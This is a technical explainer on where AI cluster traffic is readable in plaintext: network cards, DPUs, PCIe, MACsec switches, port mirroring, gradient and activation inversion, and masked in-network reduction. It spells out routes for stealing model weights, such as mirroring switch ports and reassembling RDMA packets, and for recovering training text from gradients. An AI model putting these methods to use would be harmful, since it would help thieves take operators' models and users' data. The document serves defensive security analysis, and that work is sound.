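Programs under the same account may still need permission to debug one another, which some Linux systems restrict.

### Where the encryption happens

A network card that handles MACsec, IPsec or PSP encrypts data after fetching it from memory. The data therefore crosses PCIe in plaintext, and so passes unencrypted through any PCIe switch on the way (a chip that lets several devices share connections to the CPU or to each other). Semiconductor Engineering expects the market to split into cards with only Ultra Ethernet's security layer and cards that also support IPsec for the older RDMA protocol; both types receive plaintext from the server.

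On long links between data centres, data can travel even farther before it is encrypted. According to Semiconductor Engineering, manufacturers are moving MACsec into the optical transceiver, the plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light. The chip that feeds the transceiver then handles plaintext, as does everything before it.

If the CPU encrypts the data instead, as it does for ordinary TLS connections, the network card receives only ciphertext. However, the data must first pass through host memory in plaintext, and encryption uses CPU time. Asad and Grunseid put the limit for AES-GCM with 256-bit keys at about 13.9 GB/s per CPU core. A 400-gigabit card carries 50 GB/s in each direction, so encrypting its outgoing traffic would occupy about 3.6 cores, and decrypting incoming traffic about as many. A server with eight such cards would need nearly 60 cores at full load, not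 counting the work of copying the data.

The GPU could also encrypt data in its own memory before sending it, which would protect the data everywhere outside the GPU. Without dedicated encryption hardware, the GPU would have to compute AES on its general-purpose units, which would take time away from the model. The transfers that Hu and colleagues describe in *Demystifying NCCL* don't include this encryption step. CC mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to the network card.

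### What a data processing unit adds

A data processing unit (DPU) is a SmartNIC with its own memory and operating system. Cloud providers use DPUs to run storage and networking software and to isolate customers from each other without using the server's main CPU. A customer who rents a whole physical server may therefore control its operating system fully but have no control over the DPU.

A DPU adds an administrator to the list of people who can read the data, because whoever controls its software can configure it to copy passing packets to its own memory. If the DPU does the encrypting, it also holds the keys, so the same person can read traffic that is encrypted on the cable. The DPU's processor probably couldn't keep up with copying everything at 400 gigabits per second, but a thief could collect weights over many transfers.

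DPUs also run independently of the host. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't necessarily reinstall the DPU's, so an intruder on the DPU could remain after the host is cleaned. Security software on the host wouldn't detect the DPU's activity. If the IOMMU is off, the DPU may also be able to read host memory unrelated to networking. An operator has to update, monitor and restrict access to the DPU as if it were another server.

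### What GPUDirect RDMA removes

With GPUDirect RDMA, the staging buffer is in GPU memory instead of host memory, and the network card reads it there. The version of NCCL described in *Demystifying NCCL* does this only when the card and the GPU are attached to the same PCIe switch. Data then goes from the GPU through that switch to the card, and takes the reverse path on the receiving server. Anyone watching host memory or the memory modules sees none of that traffic.

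The plaintext still crosses PCIe, the switch and the card, as the comparison for a sending server shows.

| Place | Card encrypts, no GPUDirect RDMA | Card encrypts, GPUDirect RDMA | CPU encrypts | GPU encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext before encryption |
| Host memory | Plaintext | Skipped | Plaintext before encryption | Encrypted, or skipped |
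| PCIe link to the card | Plaintext | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Network card | Plaintext | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Cable | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Even in a job that uses GPUDirect RDMA, small messages sent with NCCL's low-latency protocol go through host memory, as do the copies made during loading and offloading. A server can therefore hold a full set of weights in its page cache while all its large transfers go directly between GPU and network card.

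When data skips host memory, the network card has direct access to part of the GPU's memory. With a staging buffer, that part can be small. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) describes a design that removes the staging copy, so that cards read and write the application's own arrays. Each GPU in the job also receives the addresses of the others' arrays. This design saves work on the GPU, but it might let a compromised card reach whole arrays of weights or gradients at any time, instead of only the few megabytes in transit.

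In CC mode the GPU's firewall blocks these direct reads by ordinary network cards, so the comparison is different there.

### Reconstructing neural networks from bus traffic

Researchers showed several years ago that traffic inside a server can reveal a neural network. They worked with small image classifiers on GPUs that had no confidential-computing mode.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, tried to recover a network's architecture (its layers, their sizes and how they connect). They assumed an attacker with physical access who can record activity on PCIe and the GPU's memory bus but can't read the data. The attacker sees when GPU programs start and finish, how much data they copy, and which memory addresses they read and write.

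The experiment ran on an NVIDIA K40, which has separate memory chips on the circuit board. The researchers used NVIDIA's profiling tool, without attaching a probe, to produce the traces that a probe would have collected. They trained a small neural network on 8,500 randomly generated architectures to predict the sequence of layers from these traces. They measured error as the number of layers to insert, delete or replace to correct the prediction, divided by the length of the true sequence. The error was 2% for VGG16, 4% for ResNet34 and about 13% for NASNet, a much more complex design.

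The attack recovered no weights, but knowing the architecture made it easier to fool the network. The researchers trained substitute networks with the recovered architecture and used them to design images that the original would misclassify. These images succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% for attackers who didn't know the architecture.

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recovered the weights as well. They considered a company that sells its model inside a locked machine, so the customer has the hardware but isn't supposed to have the model. They placed a commercial PCIe protocol analyser, which engineers use for debugging, between the CPU and the GPU and recorded the traffic while the model classified a single image. They tested three consumer cards: a GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti.

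NVIDIA's software and command formats were mostly undocumented, so the researchers first studied the traffic of models they knew. Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. After that, reconstructing a model from its recording took 5 to 17 minutes. The three models had between 274,442 and about 15 million weights. The copies had the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images and lacked only parts that matter during training.

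A modern language model would be harder to capture. The analyser's buffer held 4 GB of traffic in each direction, slightly too little for a 500 MB image classifier because of the other data on the bus. The researchers pointed to a newer instrument that holds 64 GB, but a model with 70 billion weights would take up 140 GB before the extra data. An attacker could record it in parts over several loads, as the researchers suggested for large models, or watch the links to several GPUs if the operator had split the model. The attacker would also have to be recording while the model loads.

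Since then, confidential virtual machines and CC mode have added encryption to host memory and PCIe. Gu and colleagues write that this makes both attacks harder. Encryption is a strong defence for the weights because the Hermes attack needed to read the data itself.

It is less clear how well encryption prevents an attacker from recovering a model's architecture. Hu, Liang and colleagues state that their method works even when the data is encrypted, because it uses only addresses, sizes and timing. But it relied heavily on the GPU's memory bus, which on data-centre GPUs is now inside the package with the HBM. An attacker limited to PCIe would see much less, and CC mode also encrypts the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. The size and timing of transfers could still leak some information.

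None of this applies to a server with CC mode off, where weights still cross PCIe in plaintext whenever a model is loaded. Someone with the right instrument and enough time alone with the machine could record them. This is a greater risk for companies that ship models to customers on their own hardware than for a guarded data centre, where an attacker can usually get the weights more easily through root access.

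## What can a switch read when every link is encrypted?

A switch that uses MACsec can read everything it forwards, because it decrypts each frame on arrival and encrypts it again before sending it on. Its memory holds only a tiny part of a large model at any moment, so a thief would gain little from a single snapshot. Continuously copying the traffic is much more dangerous, because all the weights of a trillion-parameter model can cross one port in 20 seconds.

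### A frame's path through the switch

Ethernet carries data in frames. In a GPU cluster, a full frame usually holds about 4,000 bytes of a tensor plus its headers. A switch with MACsec on every port handles it in five steps:

1. The input port reads the security tag, a short field near the start of the frame that contains a packet number and can also identify the sender. The port uses this information and the link's key to decrypt the frame. As Extreme Networks' *MACsec Operation* explains, it also recomputes the integrity tag at the end of the frame and discards the frame if the two values differ.
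2. The plaintext frame may wait in a small input buffer if packets are arriving faster than the chip can process them. According to APNIC's *Sizing router buffers* (2023), a full input buffer drops the less important packets first, to protect the control traffic that keeps the network running.
3. The chip reads the IP header, looks up the destination and chooses an output port.
4. The frame enters the main packet buffer and queues for the output port, where a scheduler decides which queue sends next.
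5. The output port writes new Ethernet addresses for the next hop, adds a security tag with its own packet number, and encrypts the frame with the next link's key.

The frame is plaintext from the end of step 1 until step 5. That time can be very short, since Arista's *7060X6* switches for AI clusters have latencies as low as 700 nanoseconds. In a congested network, a frame can wait much longer in step 4.

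### Why routing requires decryption

MACsec leaves the Ethernet addresses readable but encrypts the IP header along with the data. A switch that forwards only by Ethernet address could therefore pass a frame along without decrypting it, and MACsec can work this way across a simple switched network. Extreme Networks warns that this fails where the devices in between have to read the IP header or the tags that separate virtual networks.

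Large GPU clusters usually route by IP address, which lets them spread traffic over many paths. Arista's *7060X6 Series Quick Look* lists up to 128 equally good paths to one destination. When a queue grows too long, the switches also mark the IP headers of passing packets so that the senders slow down. A switch can't route by IP address or mark packets this way while the IP header is encrypted.

Some operators also want to inspect the traffic. Extreme Networks points out that hop-by-hop encryption allows deep packet inspection, in which security equipment examines the contents of packets.

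In *MACsec Enhanced*, Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues (2026) propose a change that would let routers forward packets without decrypting their contents. They work for Nokia, Broadcom, Red Hat and three telephone companies, and submitted the paper to the IEEE 802.1 group. They focus mainly on carrier networks that use MPLS, a system that forwards packets by short labels placed in front of the IP header.

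One proposed scheme keeps MACsec's encryption hardware but starts encrypting later in the packet, after the IP header or the MPLS labels. The first router encrypts the payload, the routers along the way read only the header, and the last router decrypts. This would save money because the routers in the middle would not need MACsec hardware.

Routers have to change the packet header, so the integrity tag can't cover it. Someone who controls a router on the path could therefore alter the destination address without causing a tag mismatch, although whoever received the packet would still need the key to read it.

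The other weakness is that packet numbers might repeat. MACsec builds AES-GCM's starting value from the packet number, so no number may repeat under the same key. In ordinary MACsec, each port has its own key and count. Under the proposal, one flow could leave through several ports whose encryption engines share a key, so two engines might use the same number. The frame carries only 32 bits of the packet number, about 4.3 billion values, and a 400 Gb/s port sending small frames can use them up in seconds. Bidgoli and colleagues say software has about five seconds at that speed to synchronise the engines, a process they call cumbersome.

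One proposal is a 64-bit packet number whose top four bits identify the engine, so that no two engines can use the same number. Its proponents concede that enlarging the field might be difficult. AI clusters would need some way to prevent such reuse, because their switches deliberately spread single transfers across many ports.

In a GPU cluster, the scheme's benefit would depend on where encryption starts and ends. If a tensor passes through three switches between two servers, and the first and last switches run the scheme, only the middle one loses access to the plaintext. Protecting the tensor in all three would require the network cards to run the scheme, which would give operators roughly what PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security layer already offer.

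Nokia's *ANYsec*, already on sale, encrypts the contents of MPLS packets but leaves the labels readable, so routers from other manufacturers can forward them. No standard exists yet for this kind of encryption. *MAC Data Security* (Seaman, 2026) proposes a separate standard that would leave MACsec unaltered, reuse its security tag, and leave everything in front of the tag unprotected. According to the agenda for IEEE 802.1's *July 2026 Plenary Session* (2026), the group planned to draft a formal project request in September and seek approval in November. Even on that schedule, a finished standard is probably years away.

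### Where the cipher runs

A switch can use MACsec only if a circuit encrypts and decrypts traffic at the port's full speed. Marvell describes three places to put that circuit: in the switch chip, in a separate chip on the circuit board, or in the optical module that plugs into the port. Marvell, which sells chips for optical modules, recommends putting it in the module.

| Where the cipher runs | Where plaintext exists in the switch |
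|---|---|
| Switch chip | Inside the chip and any memory it uses for packets |
| Separate chip on the board | The same places, plus the circuit board between the two chips |
| Optical module | The same places as for the switch chip, plus the circuit board, the module's socket and the module itself |

Encrypting in the switch chip itself exposes the least plaintext. *Jericho2c+ Brings 7nm to Routers* (Wheeler, 2020) describes a Broadcom chip that does this for all its network ports. With the previous generation, a circuit board with 36 ports of 400 Gb/s needed 18 separate MACsec chips, and plaintext passed between each of them and the switch chips. The newer design needs no separate MACsec chips.

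Marvell argues that MACsec takes up valuable space in the switch chip, and that an operator may have to take the switch offline to upgrade it. A module is easy to replace, but this also helps an attacker with physical access, who might substitute a modified module or insert a recorder between the module and its socket, where the data is plaintext. The electrical signals there are very fast, so building a recorder would be hard, but easier than probing inside a chip.

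Marvell's modules are for long links between data centres. Shorter links inside a cluster often use copper cables or simpler optical modules, such as the linear pluggable optics that Arista's switch supports. These leave out the signal-processing chip, which contains the cipher in Marvell's design. Whether the module holds the cipher therefore matters mostly for long-distance links.

None of this matters to an attacker who controls the switch's software. The switch chip handles plaintext wherever the cipher runs.

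The claim that every link is encrypted may also exclude some cables. Wheeler describes large routers built from many separate boxes, which are joined by copper or optical cables and act as a single router. In Broadcom's chip, MACsec is part of the Ethernet ports, but the boxes exchange data through a different interface that divides packets into small cells. Wheeler's diagram shows no encryption on that interface. These cables can run between racks, so an operator of such a system should check whether they carry plaintext.

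### Do deep-buffer switches encrypt their memory?

Packets wait in memory called the packet buffer. According to Cisco (2020), manufacturers for years had to choose between slower routers with large buffers in external memory chips and faster switches with small buffers inside the switch chip. HBM then let them build fast chips with large buffers.

Broadcom's Jericho2c+ has a 64 MB buffer on the chip and 8 GB of HBM in the same package. Packets normally stay on the chip, and only congested traffic moves to HBM. Cisco's Silicon One Q200 has a similar design, with 80 MB on the chip and up to 8 GB of HBM.

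MACsec doesn't protect packets buffered in HBM, because the port has already decrypted them. The chip would have to encrypt them separately before writing them to HBM. Wheeler describes Jericho2c+ without mentioning such encryption, and neither Broadcom nor Cisco appears to have said publicly that its chips do this. It's safest to assume that the HBM holds plaintext. The same applies to Broadcom's newer Jericho4, which combines deep buffers with full-speed MACsec for AI networks, according to StorageReview.

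A physical attack on this memory would face the same obstacles as one on a GPU's HBM, because the memory is inside the package. It would also yield less, because packets usually leave a switch's HBM within milliseconds, whereas a GPU keeps its weights in HBM for weeks.

### How much of a model a switch holds

Suppose a model has one trillion weights at one byte each, or 1 TB in total. Arista's largest 7060X6 switch forwards up to 51.2 Tb/s (6.4 TB per second) and has a 165 MB buffer, which can hold about 26 microseconds of traffic at full speed. If the buffer were filled entirely with weights, it would contain 0.0165% of the model.

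Newer switches don't hold much more. NVIDIA's manual lists 160 MB for its Spectrum-6 chip, which is twice as fast as Arista's switch, but lists 256 MB elsewhere.

| Switch or chip | Speed | Buffer | Traffic it can hold | Share of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arista 7060X6-64PE | 51.2 Tb/s | 165 MB | 26 microseconds | 0.0165% |
| NVIDIA Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tb/s | 160 MB | 12.5 microseconds | 0.016% |
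| Broadcom Jericho2c+, on-chip buffer | 7.2 Tb/s | 64 MB | 71 microseconds | 0.006% |
| Broadcom Jericho2c+, HBM | 7.2 Tb/s | 8 GB | 8.9 milliseconds | 0.8% |
| Cisco Q200, on-chip buffer | 12.8 Tb/s | 80 MB | 50 microseconds | 0.008% |
| Cisco Q200, HBM | 12.8 Tb/s | 8 GB | 5 milliseconds | 0.8% |

These figures assume a full buffer, but a buffer is normally close to empty. If each frame spends 700 nanoseconds in the Arista switch, the switch holds only about 4.5 MB at full speed.

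A thief could combine snapshots, but collecting 1 TB in pieces of 165 MB would take about 6,000 of them if none overlapped. If each snapshot contained a random selection of weights, collecting 99% of the model would take nearly 28,000.

Copying traffic as it passes is much faster. A 400 Gb/s port carries 50 GB per second, so it can transfer the 1 TB model in 20 seconds. All the switch's ports together could forward it in 0.16 seconds. If the weights take two bytes each, as they often do in training, these times double.

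### Port mirroring

A thief who controls a switch wouldn't need special software to copy its traffic. Most data-centre switches offer port mirroring, which copies everything passing through one port to another, where a monitoring device collects it. Engineers use it to find faults, measure performance and look for intruders. Arista lists advanced mirroring among the AI features of its 7060X6 switches.

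When a switch mirrors traffic on an encrypted port, the copies are plaintext. Nokia's *Mirroring consideration* (2026) states that Nokia equipment mirrors packets before they reach the MACsec engine. Bidgoli and colleagues also use mirroring to explain the risk of hop-by-hop encryption, since an administrator could mirror a protected flow to an unprotected port. Encrypting the monitoring port would protect traffic on the cable to the monitoring device, but the device would still have the plaintext.

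Mirroring a port at full speed needs a lot of equipment. Copying both directions of a busy 400 Gb/s port takes 800 Gb/s of spare capacity, and the collector would need several fast drives to store 50 GB per second for each direction. A patient thief needs much less equipment, because weights may cross the same switch many times. Copying 1 TB over a 10 Gb/s connection takes about 13 minutes.

The switch's own computer has little room to store the copies. NVIDIA's manual lists an 8-core processor, 32 GB of memory and an 80 GB drive for its SN6600, a Spectrum-6 switch, so the drive could hold only 8% of the 1 TB model. An intruder would therefore need to send the copies out through a port, and that traffic would show up in the switch's counters. Operators can also regularly compare each switch's configuration with the approved one, which should reveal an unauthorised mirror unless the intruder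 has also tampered with the software that reports the configuration.

The thief then has to reassemble the model. RDMA packets contain sequence numbers, and the first packet of a write contains the destination memory address, so putting the pieces in order should be feasible. Matching them to layers takes more work, although tensor sizes would help.

One switch may also carry too little traffic to be useful to a thief. In many clusters, each of a server's eight network cards connects to a different switch, so a thief who controls one switch would get roughly an eighth of the server's traffic. Spreading transfers over several paths further divides the traffic among the switches in the middle of the network.

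### Traffic that carries weights

Weights cross the network when servers load a model from storage. Some training methods also gather parameters at each training step, which brings nearly the whole model to every server. The gathered pieces cross Ethernet switches if the GPUs that share the weights span several servers without a common NVLink network.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, adds another kind of transfer. Operators often generate the attempts on one group of GPUs and update the model on another, repeatedly broadcasting the new weights from the second group to the first. A thief who missed some packets in one broadcast could collect them from the next. The weights would have changed a little, but a mixture of two consecutive versions would probably work almost as well as either one.

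An operator most needs to protect these transfers, because a thief who records a complete one has the model and only needs to work out its architecture to use it.

### What gradients reveal

Gradients contain information about the data that produced them. When a model multiplies each token's input vector x by a matrix W, the gradient for W is the sum of every token's x multiplied by its error signal. If the training batch is small enough, an attacker can recover the individual inputs from this sum.

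Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han recovered images and text from the gradients of small batches in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They started with random inputs, computed the gradients these would produce, and adjusted the inputs until the gradients matched the observed ones.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) recovers text exactly from gradients, without repeatedly adjusting a guess. If a batch has fewer tokens than each input vector has entries, the first layer's gradient matrix contains only combinations of the input vectors in that batch. An attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose input vectors are consistent with that matrix. The method recovered batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly.

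Both attacks require the model's weights, and the condition on batch size limits *DAGER* in large training runs. A model with d = 8,192 reaches the limit with a single sequence of 8,192 tokens. An all-reduce usually mixes the data further. In a common design, GPUs form a ring, and each one adds its gradients to what it received and passes the sum on, so most packets contain sums over several GPUs. The greatest risk is probably to companies that fine-tune a public model on small batches of confidential text, because the attacker already has the starting weights.

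An attacker could also reconstruct these companies' private models from recorded gradients. With the simplest training method, the final weights equal the starting weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all the gradients. Someone who has the public starting model, knows the training settings and records every summed gradient could therefore repeat the training. Stealing a finished checkpoint is usually easier, because 1,000 training steps for a model with 70 billion weights produce 140 TB of gradients at two bytes per number, and missing packets would introduce errors.

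### What activations reveal

Activations mainly reveal what users type and what the model answers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, a standard language model never produces the same activations from two different prompts. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the prompt from its activations, one token at a time from the start. At each position, the algorithm tries possible tokens, computes the activation each would produce, and keeps the token whose activation matches. This works because the activation at a position depends only on the token there and the ones before it.

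The algorithm needs the model's weights up to the layer where the activations were recorded. A thief without those weights could still make some progress if the public can use the model, by sending their own prompts, recording the resulting activations at the switch, and training another model to translate activations back into text.

Copying the weights from activations is harder. If an observer could record the input x and output y = Wx of a single matrix W for d linearly independent inputs, where d is the length of x, they could solve for W exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used related algebra in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown change of coordinates. They used only the public interface and spent less than $20.

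However, Ethernet switches rarely carry both the input and the output of a single weight matrix, because exchanges within a layer mostly stay on NVLink. An observer at the switch usually records the input and output of a whole group of layers, and there is no comparably simple way to solve for all of those weights at once. An attacker could train their own layers to imitate the recorded behaviour, but this would take a lot of recording and computation and produce only an approximate copy.

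### What end-to-end encryption leaves visible

If the network cards encrypt the data and only they have the keys, mirroring a switch port yields ciphertext. The switch still has to read the destination, so whoever controls it can see the addresses. They can also see how much data each machine sends, and when.

Message sizes can reveal the prompt's length and details of the model. Llama 3 70B has 328 KB of KV cache per token, so an observer who knows the model and sees 2.7 GB move from the server that reads prompts to the one that writes answers can work out that the prompt had about 8,200 tokens. When a group of layers passes on one new token, it sends d numbers, where d is the model's hidden size. With d = 8,192 at two bytes each, the message is 16,384 bytes, which is a strong clue to the model's dimensions. In mixture-of-experts models, message sizes can show how many tokens each GPU receives,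 and therefore which experts are busy. The total volume of a repeated parameter gathering indicates roughly how many weights the model has.

Researchers have exploited similar patterns on the public internet. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, 2024) studied encrypted traffic from AI assistants that sent each token separately, so packet lengths revealed the lengths of word fragments. The researchers accurately reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Several providers have since added random padding to hide the lengths. *Whisper Leak* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, later showed that packet sizes and timing could still identify conversations about a chosen topic for many models.

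Cluster traffic mixes many users' requests into batches, which probably makes individual conversations harder to distinguish. The model's general structure is easier to infer, since the same pattern of messages repeats with every step. Operators can pad messages to disguise their sizes and send data at a constant rate to disguise timing, but both use network capacity that the cluster was built to save.

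End-to-end encryption can't prevent a switch from dropping or delaying packets. If the switch altered data, the receiving card would reject it, and the sender would have to send it again. In an all-reduce, every GPU waits for the slowest transfer, so one compromised switch could slow a whole training job without decrypting anything.

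## Why does reduction inside a switch need plaintext?

A switch that adds up arrays from many servers needs them unencrypted, because adding AES-GCM ciphertexts produces a total that nobody can decrypt. End-to-end encryption between network cards therefore rules out in-network reduction, in which switches do the additions of an all-reduce. Researchers have designed encryption that allows ciphertexts to be added, but it works well only with whole numbers, and training mostly uses floating-point numbers. For now, an operator who wants switches to add up gradients usually has to give them the gradients unencrypted.

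### How SHARP adds up arrays

NVIDIA's version of in-network reduction is SHARP, the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. It first appeared in switches for InfiniBand, a network technology that many AI clusters use instead of Ethernet. NVIDIA builds it into the switch chip. An all-reduce with SHARP works as follows:

1. A management program arranges some of the switches into a tree, with the servers at the bottom and one switch at the top.
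2. Each server sends its array, piece by piece, to the switch above it.
3. That switch waits until the same piece has arrived from every server or switch below it, adds the pieces number by number, and sends one total up the tree.
4. The top switch adds the totals it receives, which gives the sum over all servers.
5. The sum travels back down, and each switch copies it to every port below.

Suppose servers A, B, C and D hold the arrays [1, 5], [3, 8], [2, 6] and [7, 1]. A and B connect to one switch, which adds their arrays and sends [4, 13] to a top switch. C and D connect to another, which adds theirs and sends [9, 7] to the top switch. The top switch adds these and returns [13, 20] to all four servers.

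The switches nearest the servers read the least aggregated data. In this example, the first switch reads A's and B's arrays separately, while the top switch reads only partial sums. In a ring all-reduce, most packets already contain sums over several GPUs, which makes it harder to reconstruct training text from them. With SHARP, the lowest switch reads each server's own contribution, although the GPUs inside a server have often summed their gradients over NVLink first.

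Early versions of SHARP were less useful for AI. SHARPv1 handled small messages for scientific computing, and SHARPv2 added large messages but served one job at a time. NVIDIA explains that SHARPv3 serves several jobs in parallel by building several trees over the same switches. In a public cloud, those jobs may belong to different customers.

### How much traffic it saves

In a ring all-reduce, each of N nodes splits its array into N pieces. The nodes pass pieces around the ring for N − 1 steps, adding their own numbers to them, and then pass the finished sums around for another N − 1 steps. Each node sends 1/N of the array per step, or 2(N − 1)/N times the array in total. Pitch Patarasuk and Xin Yuan proved in 2009 that no method can send less if only the nodes do the adding. With SHARP, the switches do the adding, so each node sends its array once.

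| Nodes | Sent by each node in a ring | Sent by each node with SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × the array | 1 × the array |
| 8 | 1.75 × the array | 1 × the array |
| 64 | 1.97 × the array | 1 × the array |
| 1,024 | 1.998 × the array | 1 × the array |

Summing the 140 GB of gradients of a 70-billion-weight model across 1,024 nodes, each with one 400 Gb/s card, would take at least 5.6 seconds with a ring and at least 2.8 with SHARP. SHARP also has lower latency for small messages, because they pass through only a few levels of switches in a tree, while the ring takes 2,046 steps.

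Training speeds up by less than this, because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. NVIDIA reports that SHARPv2 doubled all-reduce bandwidth but made training of the language model BERT only 17% faster. If computation and communication didn't overlap, communication had taken about 29% of training time before the speedup. NVIDIA also says that a large service provider gained 10% to 20% on its own AI workloads. These are NVIDIA's figures for its own product, but they are modest enough to be believable.

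### What SHARP's keys do

SHARP uses several keys, none of which encrypts the arrays. They work more like passwords and labels, as NVIDIA's *SHARP in Public Cloud* describes:

- The Secret AM Key is a 64-bit number that the cloud's administrator chooses. The management program gives it to every switch, and the switches then accept configuration messages only if they contain it. Without this key, a customer's program could pose as the management program and change the network's settings.
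- The Sharp Job Key does the same for messages from a job's own servers. The management program creates a new one for each job, so one customer can't send control messages on behalf of another.
- PKEYs are partition keys, an InfiniBand feature that separates customers' traffic. SHARP can tie a customer's reserved share of the reduction trees to a PKEY.

A switch silently drops a control message with the wrong key and reports the violation to the management program. NVIDIA advises administrators to watch for many such reports, which may mean a customer is guessing keys. At a million guesses per second, trying every 64-bit key would take more than 500,000 years.

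These keys protect customers from one another but not from whoever runs the switches. The administrator sets the most powerful key, and the switches sum plaintext values whichever keys are in use. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) states that in-network reduction sends data through the network unprotected, and presents a system, described below, that attempts to fix this.

### Why a sum of ciphertexts is useless

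AES-GCM encrypts data by XORing it with unpredictable bits. If a switch adds two encrypted numbers, receivers can't reliably recover the sum of the originals, even if they know both senders' bits. Suppose server A's bits are 01, server B's are 10, and both servers send the same number from 0 to 3. The encrypted numbers add up to 3 whichever number the servers send, so receivers can't tell whether the true sum is 0, 2, 4 or 6. The switch therefore has to decrypt the data before adding it.

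| Both servers send | A's ciphertext | B's ciphertext | Total at the switch | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The switch's total is always 3, whether the correct sum is 0, 2, 4 or 6, so the receivers can't recover the sum even with the keys. XOR encryption flips each bit independently, while addition carries from one bit to the next, so adding before decrypting can give a different result from decrypting before adding. If the switch combined the ciphertexts by XOR instead, the receivers could remove both sets of key bits, but they would be left with the XOR of the gradients, which is useless for training.

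The tag fails for a similar reason. To compute it, AES-GCM multiplies the ciphertext by a secret number and XORs the result with another secret number that changes with every message. In a toy version with multiplier 2, ciphertexts 3 and 1, and changing numbers 5 and 9, the tags are 6 XOR 5 = 3 and 2 XOR 9 = 11.

The switch adds the ciphertexts to get 4. For that ciphertext, a receiver would compute the tag 13 with the first changing number, 1 with the second, and 4 with the two combined by XOR. The switch has only the tags 3 and 11, which give 14 when added and 8 when XORed. Neither result matches a tag the receiver could compute, so it rejects the packet. The real cipher multiplies 128-bit blocks under special rules, but the result is the same. The tag is meant to reveal any change to the ciphertext, including the addition of another server's data.

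A switch with the key could decrypt the data, add it and encrypt the result, but it would then be handling plaintext. Chrapek and colleagues also point out that in networks that choose routes dynamically, nobody knows in advance which switches will do the adding, so every switch would need the keys.

### Masks that survive addition

Additive masks avoid this problem. Each sender adds a secret random number, the mask, to its value and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^32. A 32-bit adder produces this remainder automatically because it drops any bits that don't fit.

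Suppose three servers want to add 5, 12 and 7.

| Server | Value | Mask | What the switch receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4,000,000,000 | 4,000,000,005 |
| B | 12 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,012 |
| C | 7 | 2,500,000,000 | 2,500,000,007 |

The switch's total is 7,500,000,024, which leaves 3,205,032,728 after the switch drops the overflow. The masks add up to 7,500,000,000, which leaves 3,205,032,704 after the same step. The receivers subtract the second remainder from the first and get 24, the correct sum.

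If every mask is equally likely to be any 32-bit number, so is every masked value, which therefore reveals nothing about the original value to the switch. Servers can generate masks from shared keys with AES, so they don't have to send the masks to each other. But they must never reuse a mask. If a server masked 5 and later 9 with the same number, the switch could subtract one masked value from the other and get the difference, 4.

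The idea predates AI clusters. Claude Castelluccia and colleagues used it in 2009 for wireless sensor networks, and Google researchers developed a related scheme for training models on users' phones, in which the company's server can recover only the sum of the phones' updates.

Masking gradients is harder because they are floating-point numbers. The servers have to multiply each gradient by an agreed factor and round it to a whole number, and the total must still fit in 32 bits. With 1,024 servers, the total can be 1,024 times as large as any single value, which uses up 10 bits and leaves 22 for each value. If the largest gradient is 0.01, the rounded values are about 5 billionths apart, and gradients much smaller than that become zero. SwitchML, a 2021 system for in-network reduction without encryption, used the same conversion because its switches couldn't add floating-point numbers. It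 chose a separate factor for each small block of gradients, and models still trained normally.

The size of the numbers is a bigger obstacle. Operators often send gradients in 16-bit formats, and converting them to 32-bit integers doubles the traffic. In-network reduction at most halves traffic, so the conversion cancels the saving. 16-bit integers would avoid this, but summing across 1,024 servers requires 10 spare bits to prevent overflow, which leaves only 6 bits for each value.

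### How HEAR hides data from the switch

HEAR implements masking for MPI, the standard programming interface for communication on supercomputers. Users load it alongside an existing program, and it masks the data before each all-reduce and unmasks the result. Its threat model treats the participating processes as trusted and everything else in the network, including the network cards, as untrusted. The processes run in protected environments or on servers the user trusts. Chrapek and colleagues give a malicious system administrator as an example attacker.

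In the simple scheme above, each receiver has to generate every server's masks to find their total, which would be slow with thousands of servers. HEAR avoids this by making the masks cancel. Suppose three processes hold the values 5, 12 and 7 and have the secret numbers 10, 20 and 30. The first adds 10 to its value and subtracts 20, the second adds 20 and subtracts 30, and the last adds 30. The results are −5, 2 and 37, which total 34. The 20s and 30s cancel, so subtracting the first process's 10 gives the true total, 24. Each process generates two random numbers per value to encrypt and one to decrypt, however many processes there are.

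This efficiency weakens security if an attacker gets into one of the servers. The second process knows its own key and, for decryption, the first process's key. Anyone who controlled both the second process and the switch could therefore unmask the first process's array. HEAR's threat model excludes this attack by trusting all the processes.

Floating-point numbers need a different scheme. Adding a huge random number to a small gradient would round the gradient away, so HEAR multiplies instead. Every process multiplies its value by the same secret factor, the switch adds the products, and the receivers divide the sum by the factor. In the paper's example, the values are 224 and 640 and the factor is 12,288. The switch adds 2,752,512 and 7,864,320 to get 10,616,832. Dividing by 12,288 gives 864, the sum of the original values.

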